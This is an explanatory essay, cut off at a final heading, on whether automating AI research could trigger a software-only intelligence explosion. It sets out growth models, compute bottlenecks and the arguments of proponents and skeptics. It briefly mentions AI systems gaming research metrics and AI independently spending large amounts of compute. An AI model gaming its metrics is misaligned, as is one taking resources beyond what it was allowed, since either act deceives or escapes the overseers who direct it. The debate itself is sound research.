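# Where proponents and skeptics of a software-only intelligence explosion disagree

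## What is in dispute, and how researchers model it

A software-only intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do better research, and progress keeps accelerating while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. Experts disagree about whether this would happen once AI can do the work of AI researchers, even though they accept much of the same data. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) ask how much faster progress would go if a million AI systems, each better than the best human researchers, all worked on improving AI. Some experts expect several years of progress within one year, while others expect the speed-up to run into an obstacle and fade.

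The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

### Chips, software and the loop

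AI systems improve for two broad reasons. The first is more computing power, or compute, which developers get by buying more or better chips. They divide it between training models (training compute), testing ideas (experiment compute) and running finished models (inference compute). The second is better software, which in this debate means everything apart from the chips: algorithms, data, training methods and the tools around a model.

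*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes software improvements that reduce the compute AI needs from those that make it more capable. Its example of the first kind, a gain in algorithmic efficiency, is that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Its example of the second is turning the language model GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT, which could hold a useful conversation. That gain is much harder to quantify. The distinction blurs in practice, because a developer who can train the same model with half the compute can also use the full amount to train a stronger one.

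*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop. As AI systems get better and faster at AI R&D, the research and engineering that improves AI systems, they enlarge the effective research workforce. That workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Chips could also be part of such a loop, and *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, treats the software loop as one of three. Software gets separate attention because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better chips usually wait on years of manufacturing and construction. Holding chips fixed is a simplification, since companies would presumably keep buying them, and Forethought notes that the additional chips would make an explosion more likely.

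Much of the argument is about what would happen after full automation of AI R&D, the point at which AI systems can do every task in AI research without people. Chan and colleagues estimate that, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Forethought roughly guesses that software efficiency, which it took to be doubling about every six months, might then double every month or two. A skeptic can accept this one-time jump when the AI workforce arrives and still dispute whether the pace would keep rising afterwards.

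### One phrase, several tests

Writers use "intelligence explosion" for quite different outcomes. In Forethought's report, the criterion is acceleration, meaning that each doubling of software quality comes sooner than the last with chips fixed. Ho and Whitfill describe multiple years of AI progress within a single year. Chan and colleagues require years of advances in months or less, though they concede that a precise definition is tricky. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) requires effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) to grow by at least five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, in under a year without more hardware. These differences don't match the divide between proponents and skeptics, since Tom Davidson of Forethought contributed to three of these works and each uses a different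 test.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) criticize inconsistent use of the related term "recursive self-improvement." They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor or training compute. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for cases where capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

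The same scenario can pass one of these tests and fail another. In a case that Forethought works through, full automation brings the doubling time of software down to one month, and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year and much more slowly after that. Forethought calls this a fizzle because progress decelerates throughout. But a 30-fold gain is almost five doublings, which would take about two and a half years at one doubling every six months. The case therefore counts as an explosion if the test is several years of software progress in one year. The result also depends on the baseline, since Forethought thinks a 30-fold gain is perhaps similar to what the best AI systems already achieve in a year when growth in chips and spending is included.

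The reverse case is just as easy to build. If software's first doubling takes six months and each later doubling takes 94% as long as the one before, progress accelerates throughout but takes more than seven years to reach ten times its starting pace. Two people could agree on every number in both cases and still disagree about which one counts as an intelligence explosion.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Each round of improvement takes some time, because someone or something has to design and train the next system. Unless that time shrinks toward zero fast enough, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and capability stays finite however large each improvement is. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity. Proponents think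 only that a curve that reaches infinity in finite time could fit a substantial part of the path before something stops the growth.

Acceleration without outside help is the most useful core idea. Chan and colleagues consider it necessary but not sufficient for an explosion as they define it, and the standard model was built to test for it.

### The standard model

Most of the formal work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research drives growth in a whole economy. Applied to AI, it reads:

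dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- A is software quality, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises.
- E is effective research labor: people, or AI systems counted by how much human research they can match.
- λ (lambda) sets how much extra researchers add. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1 they add less than that, because they duplicate each other's work and are hard to coordinate. Ord calls this the "stepping-on-toes" effect.
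- β (beta) sets how much harder improvement becomes as software gets better, the "fishing-out" effect. If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same, the percentage growth rate halves every time software quality doubles.

With a fixed workforce and β above zero, percentage growth slows. That fits the record in fields from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required increasing research effort.

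Full automation changes the equation because E no longer depends on hiring. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Putting E = kA into the equation, with k a constant, gives dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), where c is another constant. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, c · A^(λ−β). This rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r = λ/β exceeds 1. When r equals 1, growth continues at a steady percentage rate, and when r is below 1 it slows. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which has the same threshold.)

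Forethought interprets r, the returns to research effort, as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling software once therefore requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of about 1.41 (the square root of 2) if r = 2, and by a factor of 4 if r = 0.5. The table starts with 100 AI researchers and covers three doublings of software, assuming that λ = 1 and that the workforce doubles each time software does.

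| Software doubling | AI researchers at work | Researcher-years needed, r = 2 | Time taken, r = 2 | Researcher-years needed, r = 0.5 | Time taken, r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 100 | 100 | 12 months | 100 | 12 months |
| Second | 200 | 141 | 8.5 months | 400 | 24 months |
| Third | 400 | 200 | 6 months | 1,600 | 48 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the cases differ in whether the difficulty grows faster than the workforce. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is also the gap in Good's argument. A machine that can design a better machine does not guarantee an explosion, because the next improvement may be so much harder to find that the extra ability doesn't make up for it.

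The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how quickly it does so. If λ were 0.5 and β 0.25, r would still be 2, but each doubling would take 84% as long as the last instead of 71%.

If the r = 2 columns continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months, which is a sign that the equation no longer applies. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits. Ho and Whitfill's more immediate worry is that economists built the equation for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, while people in this debate apply it to inputs that grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation also has no cap on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would make unlimited progress in five minutes, with no time to run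 an experiment.

It is also unclear what A measures. If better software means software that needs less compute to run, the step to more researchers is straightforward. If it means more capable software, modelers must decide how many ordinary researchers one smarter researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number rises in proportion, which they call potentially questionable. Ord remarks that the efficiency version describes a "labour explosion" and does not model intelligence itself. The error could go in either direction. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak early language model, would arguably achieve little. However, a modest gain in intelligence might help research more than a great many extra copies would.

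### What the equation leaves out

Chan and colleagues name four frictions that push against the loop:

- Diminishing returns. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and additional researchers may duplicate each other's efforts or struggle to work in parallel.
- Compute and data. Experiments need computing power and models need data to train on, so slow growth in either may slow software progress.
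- Hard-to-automate tasks. Work that AI cannot yet do could hold up the rest.
- Time-intensive processes. A training run can take three months or more, and extra researchers do not necessarily shorten the wait.

The equation captures only diminishing returns, through λ and β. Whether the missing inputs matter depends on how well research labor can substitute for them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent.

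Suppose a bakery has one oven and hires more bakers. The first few raise output a lot by shaping loaves faster, packing the oven better and keeping it going at night. Once the oven is full around the clock, another baker adds nothing. In this case σ is below 1, and the scarcer input sets a ceiling on output. In a house with both a gas heater and an electric one, σ is well above 1, because the owner can stay warm by turning up the electric heater if gas runs short. When σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but adding more of only one input brings smaller and smaller gains.

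AI R&D depends on researchers, human or artificial, and on compute for experiments. If compute is fixed, it can put a low ceiling on how much additional researchers speed up progress. In the formula Forethought uses to discuss compute, if σ (the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs) were 0.5 and the inputs carried equal weight, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would only double the pace of software progress.

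This is why r above 1 isn't enough to settle the argument in proponents' favor. Ho and Whitfill show that if sustained growth in research needs both labor and experiment compute, and compute barely grows, then compute eventually limits the pace of research and the feedback loop breaks down whatever the value of r. At σ = 1 the loop can survive, but r multiplied by labor's share of research spending must exceed 1. If half the money went to compute, r would have to be above 2. Such a compute bottleneck is plausible, but nobody has measured it well. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of a model to data from four AI companies and got divergent results.

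### Common ground and open questions

Few skeptics deny that AI is speeding up AI research. Nathan Lambert, who rejects a fast takeoff in the March 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, writes that AI tools are abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs and that "the models are performing self-improvement." But Lambert argues that friction will reduce the gains, so that in hindsight progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential. Proponents accept friction too. They include diminishing returns in their models and expect progress to hit limits at some point. There is also some agreement about the present. Cunningham and colleagues, in a rough calculation, and Chan and colleagues both conclude that the loop of AI improving AI is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, and both think it is getting stronger.

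Proponents and skeptics disagree about magnitudes, starting with whether r is above 1 for AI software and whether more thinking can make up for a fixed supply of chips. The chip question depends partly on whether results from small experiments hold at the scale of the largest models. If they don't, each generation of software will take more compute to test than the last. Researchers also disagree about how far software could improve before it hits a limit. Another dispute is whether AI can acquire research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile questions and experiments and interpreting the results. Some skeptics reject the focus on research altogether and expect AI to change the world mainly through use across the economy.

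## The case for a software-only intelligence explosion

Proponents argue from four premises:

1. AI systems will take over AI R&D early, before most other work.
2. Companies will then be able to run a great many copies of those systems, so research effort will jump.
3. Better software goes straight back into research, while better chips take years.
4. Software has improved fast enough, relative to the effort behind it, for the loop to outrun diminishing returns.

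The main statement of this argument is Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's March 2025 report for Forethought. If the first three premises are true, progress gets a large one-time boost. The pace keeps rising only if the fourth is also true.

### Why AI research could go early

Chan and colleagues expect AI R&D to be among the first kinds of work that AI automates. The work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Automating it would also give a company a large competitive advantage, and AI companies have better data on their own workflows than on anyone else's.

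In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that some AI research tasks are well suited to training AI because progress on them is easy to measure. For example, a developer can ask a model to train a tiny language model on eight chips, reward it for reaching a set level of accuracy sooner, and repeat this with thousands of similar tasks. Greenblatt thinks such tasks suit AI training even better than mathematics does, because a mathematician often can't tell whether a proof is nearly finished, while a researcher trying to train a model twice as fast can see when the work is halfway done. Greenblatt expects the skill models learn this way to carry over to real research, but to be weakest in decisions about very large experiments, because researchers get only a few tries at those.

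AI already does some AI R&D. Chan and colleagues report, citing Anthropic, that AI completed 26% of the company's R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. They also note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

### From one system to millions

The second premise follows because training a leading AI system takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained the system can afterwards run a huge number of copies. In 2025 Forethought estimated that number at probably hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. Davidson had made an early version of the argument in 2023 in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a post on Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper's blog, claiming that a lab whose AI could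 fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold.

Chan and colleagues calculate the size of this workforce from tokens, the small chunks of text that language models read and write. They estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. For the tokens in a day of research, they use a benchmark of AI R&D tasks on which models produced about 5 × 10^5 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours. The division is then:

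10^13 tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is 20 million. Chan and colleagues allow for the number of tokens per researcher-day being about ten times higher or lower, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The calculation assumes that OpenAI uses all its inference compute for research, although the company also has customers to serve. With a tenth of that compute, the central estimate would be 2 million. A more important assumption, which Chan and colleagues state openly, is that expert-level systems will need about as much compute to run as today's systems. The benchmark figure measures how much text models produced in a working day, not how much they would need to produce to match a day of an expert's work.

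Forethought considered a pessimistic case in which the first systems to match experts need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one second. If they needed 1,000 seconds, Chan and colleagues' central estimate would shrink to 20,000 researchers and the bottom of their range to 2,000. Leading companies already employ thousands, so at the low end there would be no jump.

The penalty probably wouldn't last, though. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a thousandfold penalty would disappear in one to three years. Some of the fall came from cheaper hardware, so the penalty would take longer to disappear if hardware were held fixed. High running costs are therefore more likely to delay a large workforce than to prevent one.

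### Feeding the gains back

Other technologies have feedback loops that aren't considered explosive, such as better chips running better chip-design tools. Chan and colleagues think AI differs because it could replace people in a growing share of research, so that each software advance speeds up more of the process. They estimate that after full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

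Unlike other software improvements, a new model that takes months to train cannot go straight back into research. Forethought replies that developers can spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter training. If a training run takes two months and training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut the run to about 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. Progress could continue to accelerate if each run were somewhat shorter than the last. Developers could also improve an existing model through better prompts, tools and short rounds of further training. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion, not prevent it, but they concede that shortening every run might use up so much of the gains that progress stops accelerating.

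For the fourth premise, Forethought first estimated how fast software improves. One estimate was that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every eight months, but this leaves out improvements made after the main training run. Another was that the cost of running a model of a given quality halves every 3.6 months, but this includes the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson chose a figure between the two, about six months. They then compared software's growth with growth in the number of researchers and guessed that r, the returns to research effort, is between about 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 once the number of chips stops growing.

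The second range includes values above and below 1, so Forethought's estimates are also consistent with no explosion. Eth and Davidson call an explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed fixed and nobody intervened, but add that "we can't be confident either way."

### The 2026 restatement

By September 2026 the argument had more prominent backers. Chan and colleagues' paper has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and the academic computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper is not an independent check on Forethought's reasoning, but it does show that senior people at the companies automating AI research take the possibility seriously.

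Chan and colleagues find that the evidence on diminishing returns favors an explosion, but they describe the data as limited and the models as stylized. They call the evidence on compute mixed. Their only evidence on tasks that resist automation is indirect and comes from a theoretical model that covers hardware as well as software. They have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow an explosion. They conclude that a "coherent pathway" to an explosion exists and fits what researchers know so far, which is a weaker claim than Forethought's "decently likely."

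They also discuss data limits, which Forethought barely addressed. They cite a projection that, after 2028, new internet text will appear too slowly to sustain progress even at today's pace. Developers have partly got around this in mathematics and coding by having models attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. AI R&D suits this method because an AI agent can make a change, run a test and see whether the result improved. In biology, the feedback comes from the physical world and is slower, noisier or more expensive. If that difference persists, the loop could make AI systems excellent at AI research well before it made them excellent at biology.

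### The argument in reverse

The most intuitive part of the case is a thought experiment from Chan and colleagues that requires no estimate of r. If there were a tenth as many AI researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast, progress would probably slow dramatically. If so, more and faster researchers should speed it up.

Greenblatt and Lifland work this out with three imaginary companies in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025). All three have the same total compute, equal to 10 million H100 chips (a widely used AI chip) running for a year.

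| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median of a leading AI company | Usual mix at a leading AI company | On a par with the world's 100 best |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after full automation. Its AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match everything SlowCorp achieves in at most a tenth of its year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so Greenblatt expects it to speed up progress at least 10 times, and more likely about 20.

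The weak point is the assumption that increasing an input speeds up progress by the same factor that an equivalent cut slows it. Greenblatt and Lifland themselves give a counterexample, in which a wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the crop, but a hundred times the usual water hardly helps. Gains are also smaller than losses in the earlier example where σ is 0.5, labor and compute carry equal weight, and compute is fixed. If L is the research workforce as a multiple of today's, the pace of progress relative to today is 2 ÷ (1 + 1/L). A workforce a tenth the size makes progress 5.5 times slower, while one ten times the size makes it only 1.8 times faster. When σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, the same two changes slow progress or speed it up by a factor of about 3.2.

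So someone can agree that SlowCorp would struggle badly and still expect little from AutomatedCorp. The reversal argument is effective against the view that researchers contribute little today, but it assumes the point in dispute when the objection is that compute is the scarce input.

Greenblatt and Lifland have two replies. First, they argue that the compute available for AI research grew by more than seven orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2025 and research kept progressing throughout, so it is unlikely that people and chips are useful only in a narrow ratio. Second, they imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose AI researchers are no better than our median ones. To these aliens, a company like NormalCorp would be what an automated AI company is to us, and they could predict from the same bottleneck argument that it would achieve little. They would be wrong,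 and without measurements we have no reason to think our own position is different. This is a fair reason not to assume that extra labor stops helping at our current level, but it doesn't show how much extra labor would help.

A commenter on the *Slow corporations* post also objected that SlowCorp would fail partly because today's methods don't suit a company with 625,000 chips per researcher and too little time to finish an ordinary training run. An industry that had always worked under those conditions would have developed other methods, such as training runs that finish in a day. Compute did grow by seven orders of magnitude, but over more than a decade, so researchers had time to adapt. Part of SlowCorp's loss therefore comes from sudden disruption, and that part doesn't imply a corresponding gain for AutomatedCorp when the comparison is reversed.

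In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that AI labor has already sped up research roughly twofold, based on the evaluation group METR's assessment of Anthropic, and that this rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. The σ = 0.5 example allows at most a twofold speed-up. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute becomes a bottleneck a bit later, and calls an explosion "far from inevitable."

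### Where proponents differ

Proponents disagree about how much AI progress would follow from full automation. Greenblatt's median guess is four or five years of progress in one year. Greenblatt estimates that five years of overall progress would require about eight years' worth of progress in algorithms, because the supply of chips would not be growing at its usual rate. Greenblatt made this case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, a longtime skeptic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

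Proponents also place the start of the process at different points. Forethought's analysis begins once AI can do every research task. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR uses an earlier milestone called "parity," when taking away the AI systems would slow research more than taking away the people. People would still be better at many parts of the job, but Cotra expects parity to provide the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands, and to lead within another year to "supremacy," when research would go faster without any human involvement.

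The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, is the most confident about timing. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that in 2027 a company would prefer having only AI researchers to having only the best human researchers, unless someone deliberately slows AI development. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives a similarly early date, with superintelligence arriving within a year, but presents it as a naive extrapolation that holds if the acceleration compounds.

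Davidson separates when AI will automate research from whether an explosion would follow. METR's findings shifted Davidson's view strongly on the first question but only moderately on the second. Forethought connects the two, arguing that the sooner full automation comes, the less of the available software improvement people will have used up, and the better the chance that r is still above 1.

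## The case against it

Skeptics of a software-only intelligence explosion reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Nathan Lambert thinks self-improvement is real but slowed too much by friction. Ramez Naam thinks the feedback loop is several times too weak to cause an explosion. Arvind Narayanan thinks a company could automate its research tasks without making much faster progress.

They don't even agree on what has happened so far. Naam argued in September 2026 that there was no sign of AI progress accelerating. In November the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also play down the likelihood of an explosion, found that progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last, according to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

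### Lambert: friction at every step

Lambert works on training open language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects. In a March 2026 essay there, *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert argues that an explosion needs a loop that meets three conditions. The loop must be closed, so that models can keep improving models. It must amplify itself, so that each new model brings a bigger improvement than the last. And it must keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert thinks friction undermines all three conditions, and names three sources of it.

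The first objection is that AI can automate too narrow a range of research. AI agents can already work toward a single measurable target, such as lowering a model's loss (its error in predicting text it has not seen). But people don't always find a model with a lower loss more useful, and the best researchers make many ideas work together instead of improving one score. Lambert says that over 90% of the challenge of good post-training (the work done on a model after its main training run) is in the last 1–3% of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at other things.

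*State of play of AI progress*, Lambert's April 2025 response on Interconnects to the *AI 2027* scenario, gives an example. While building the model Tülu 3, Lambert's team found that a small set of artificial instruction-following examples also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls the discovery lucky and doubts that anyone could have made it by optimizing a score.

The second friction is that adding more agents brings smaller and smaller gains. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day, and Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share p of a job can be split among N workers, then:

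speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 90% of a job can be done in parallel, ten workers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one worker, and a hundred finish it 9.2 times as fast. No number of workers can make it more than ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth has to be done in sequence.

Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone that picks up its own speaker until only noise is left. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that large groups of agents will bring dramatic gains.

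The third friction is resources and politics. Company leaders decide who gets scarce compute. Lambert estimates that early AI-run optimization uses less than $1 million of resources a day, and doubts that companies will let AI systems independently use billions of dollars' worth of compute. In March Lambert said this friction wasn't substantial, but by September *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) called it "a major factor."

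Lambert still expects AI to automate engineering and then much of basic model research, such as choosing a model's settings and architecture. The next step would require either coordinating thousands of agents or finding a new paradigm, which Lambert doubts faster optimization will produce. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a related argument about diminishing returns, but limits it to the current paradigm and allows that self-improving systems could find a way out. The essay predicts that researchers and AI agents would at first do this together.

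Proponents have answers to the first two frictions. Their standard model already accounts for wasted parallel effort through the parameter λ, so they disagree with Lambert about how much effort is wasted. The ceiling in Amdahl's law depends on how long the sequential part takes. If AI took over that last tenth and did it ten times as fast, the ceiling in the example would rise from 10 to 100. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Smith, says today's AI works about ten times as fast as people. The second friction is therefore strongest while people supervise the agents. After full automation, the time and compute that experiments need would matter more.

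In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) addresses an objection from Cindy Wu that is close to Lambert's point about the first friction. Wu argues that before AI can improve on a metric, someone has to define one that captures the real goal and that AI can't game, and that defining it is most of the work. Patel replies that good metrics exist, such as loss on text held back from training and how quickly an AI system masters a video game it has never seen. Patel also argues that breakthroughs in learning methods spread beyond their first use. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating images.

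Lambert and Patel agree that data matters more than many people assume, but disagree about whether AI could take over the work of improving it. In 2025 Lambert called data research the foundation of progress in algorithms and expected AI to struggle with it. Patel later worked with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, on a comparison of training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the main training run, than better architectures did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better artificial data. Patel points out that machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other fields, so AI systems that do machine-learning research could take it over. This is a good reply for pre-training, but it doesn't address post-training, the source of Lambert's best examples of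 intuition and luck.

Proponents and skeptics also disagree about whether AI research resembles mathematics. In 2025 Lambert saw no sign that language models were following the path of AlphaGo, which became far better than any person at the board game Go by training on that game alone. By September 2026 Lambert accepted that mathematics had seen unusual progress, but thought it "an exception, rather than a rule." Soon afterwards AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel expects AI research to progress the same way because it also has results that AI can check and practice on thousands of times. The mathematics result removes one reason for doubt, that language models might never go far beyond people in any field, but it is still unclear whether AI research is similar enough to mathematics.

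### Naam: a loop that is too weak

Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is usually optimistic about technology. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but concludes from the best current data that this feedback is about 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, and even further from causing runaway improvement.

As a simplified example of what such a gap would mean, suppose the strength of the loop is the share of each improvement that comes back as further improvement. A loop with a strength of 1 sustains itself, so if today's loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, its strength is 0.1 to 0.2. Ten units of improvement from people and new chips then lead to another one or two units, which lead to at most 0.4 more, and so on, for a total of 11.1 to 12.5 units. AI adds something, but progress still depends almost entirely on people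 and chips.

Smith summarizes the evidence behind Naam's view as four arguments:

- OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
- AI research has diminishing returns, so each increase in AI capability should speed up research by less.
- Faster progress would therefore take exponentially more of other resources, such as compute and money.
- The rate of AI progress shows no sign of increasing.

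Naam also compares measured progress with the path in *AI 2027* and with forecasts of time horizons (the length of tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate), and argues that real-world research looks nothing like either. Naam adds that better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace, because each step is harder than the last. In that case, AI could do a growing share of research without speeding up progress.

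The figure of 5 to 10 is rough. Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses a model from the Elasticity Institute, the group of economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, according to Paradigm's *RSI Simulator*. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of those economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, describe the paper's estimates as "very loose" and a first draft. But even if Naam had underestimated the loop's strength by a factor of three, it would still be too weak to sustain itself. Naam also wants better data, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that this forecast could well do the same.

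Naam's fourth argument has held up worst. In its assessment of Anthropic, published in November, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Smith cautions that METR relied on Anthropic's internal measure of capability and on private data. Salvaggio objects that the tests cover only problems that fit on a test, and that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Even with those reservations, it is no longer safe to say there is no sign of acceleration. But a one-year speed-up doesn't settle Naam's main claim, which is about whether the gains feed back strongly enough to sustain themselves.

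Proponents can also reply that Naam measured the loop too early. Their argument is about a company whose AI does all the research, and today's AI does only part of it. That part is growing fast, according to Anthropic's figures. If the loop is weak because people still do most of the research, it could get stronger quickly, but if it is weak because ideas are getting harder to find, automation may not help enough. Naam thinks both are true, and the second is the more serious problem for proponents.

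### Narayanan: from delegated tasks to an explosion

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, wrote a September 2026 note on the Substack account aisnakeoil about an Anthropic chart tracking the automation of the company's work. He argued that readers who took the chart as evidence that an intelligence explosion was near were conflating six different things, none of which guarantees the next: task delegation, task automation, process automation, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

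A researcher who asks an AI system to write the code for an experiment and then checks it is delegating the task. If the system is so reliable that nobody needs to check its work, it has automated the task. To automate the whole research process, AI would also have to choose the experiment, interpret the result and decide what to do next. Even then, it could run more experiments without producing better models sooner. Faster progress might not make the next AI system better at research, and if it did, the gains could still shrink with each round.

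For the early steps, Narayanan relies on what happened in software engineering. In 2025 many people hoped or feared that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. Many companies and teams have since roughly reached that point, but they still need engineers. They release software moderately faster, though it is unclear whether users are better off. Code quality, long-term maintenance and burnout have become problems. Narayanan admits that the precedent guarantees nothing, but thinks we should expect the same in AI research by default, and that automation there "won't be a phase change."

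Automation may also fail to speed up progress because of what Narayanan calls the "production-progress paradox." Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. Narayanan thinks this happens because people can see productivity at once but recognize progress only in hindsight, so they end up pursuing productivity instead. AI could make this worse, because researchers who use similar models will come to have similar ideas. Narayanan thinks it is probably too early to tell whether this will hurt companies that are moving to AI-led research.

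Narayanan also found that AI agents have limited creativity and judgment in open-ended research, but leaves these limits out of the argument because developers may soon overcome them. Narayanan expects the lasting human bottleneck to be the work between tasks, which people can't specify well enough to hand over to AI.

Patel accepts part of this. Patel has long argued that missing learning abilities make AI less productive in ordinary jobs, and thinks it naive to conclude from GPT-6 that AI can automate all white-collar work. But Patel considers AI research an exception because it has so many measures that researchers can check. On this view, AI systems that were good at research but mediocre at most other things could make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, producing AI with much broader abilities.

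That also partly answers the production-progress paradox. A company knows within days whether a new training method lowers a model's loss, whereas a biologist may wait years to learn whether a finding mattered. The answer is incomplete if Lambert is right that a model's loss can fall without the model becoming more useful. Loss could then fall faster while usefulness improved no faster than before.

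Narayanan's last objection is that self-improvement wouldn't necessarily lead to superintelligence, because "the bottlenecks are external." Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* replies to a similar objection. It argues that if AI designed an algorithm that could learn from far fewer examples, the algorithm would very likely work on real-world tasks too, just as the one behind AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go. Forethought accepts that a shortage of data would slow an explosion. Such an algorithm would still need some experience of the outside world, so it would reduce the external bottlenecks but not remove them.

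### Which skeptics deny acceleration

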